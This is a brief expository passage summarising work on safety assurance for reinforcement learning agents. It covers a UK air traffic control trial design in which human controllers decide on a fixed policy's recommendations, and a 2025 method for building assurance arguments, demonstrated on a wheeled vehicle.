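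Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* finds no established regulatory route in Britain for using such agents in live airspace. It describes an imagined trial in which a fixed policy only recommends instructions for aircraft. A human controller decides whether to pass them on, a safety officer watches, and the program records every recommendation and response.

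Developers can organize their evidence in an assurance argument, a document that connects each safety claim to the evidence for it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts a method for supervised learning to produce such arguments for reinforcement learning, and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding.
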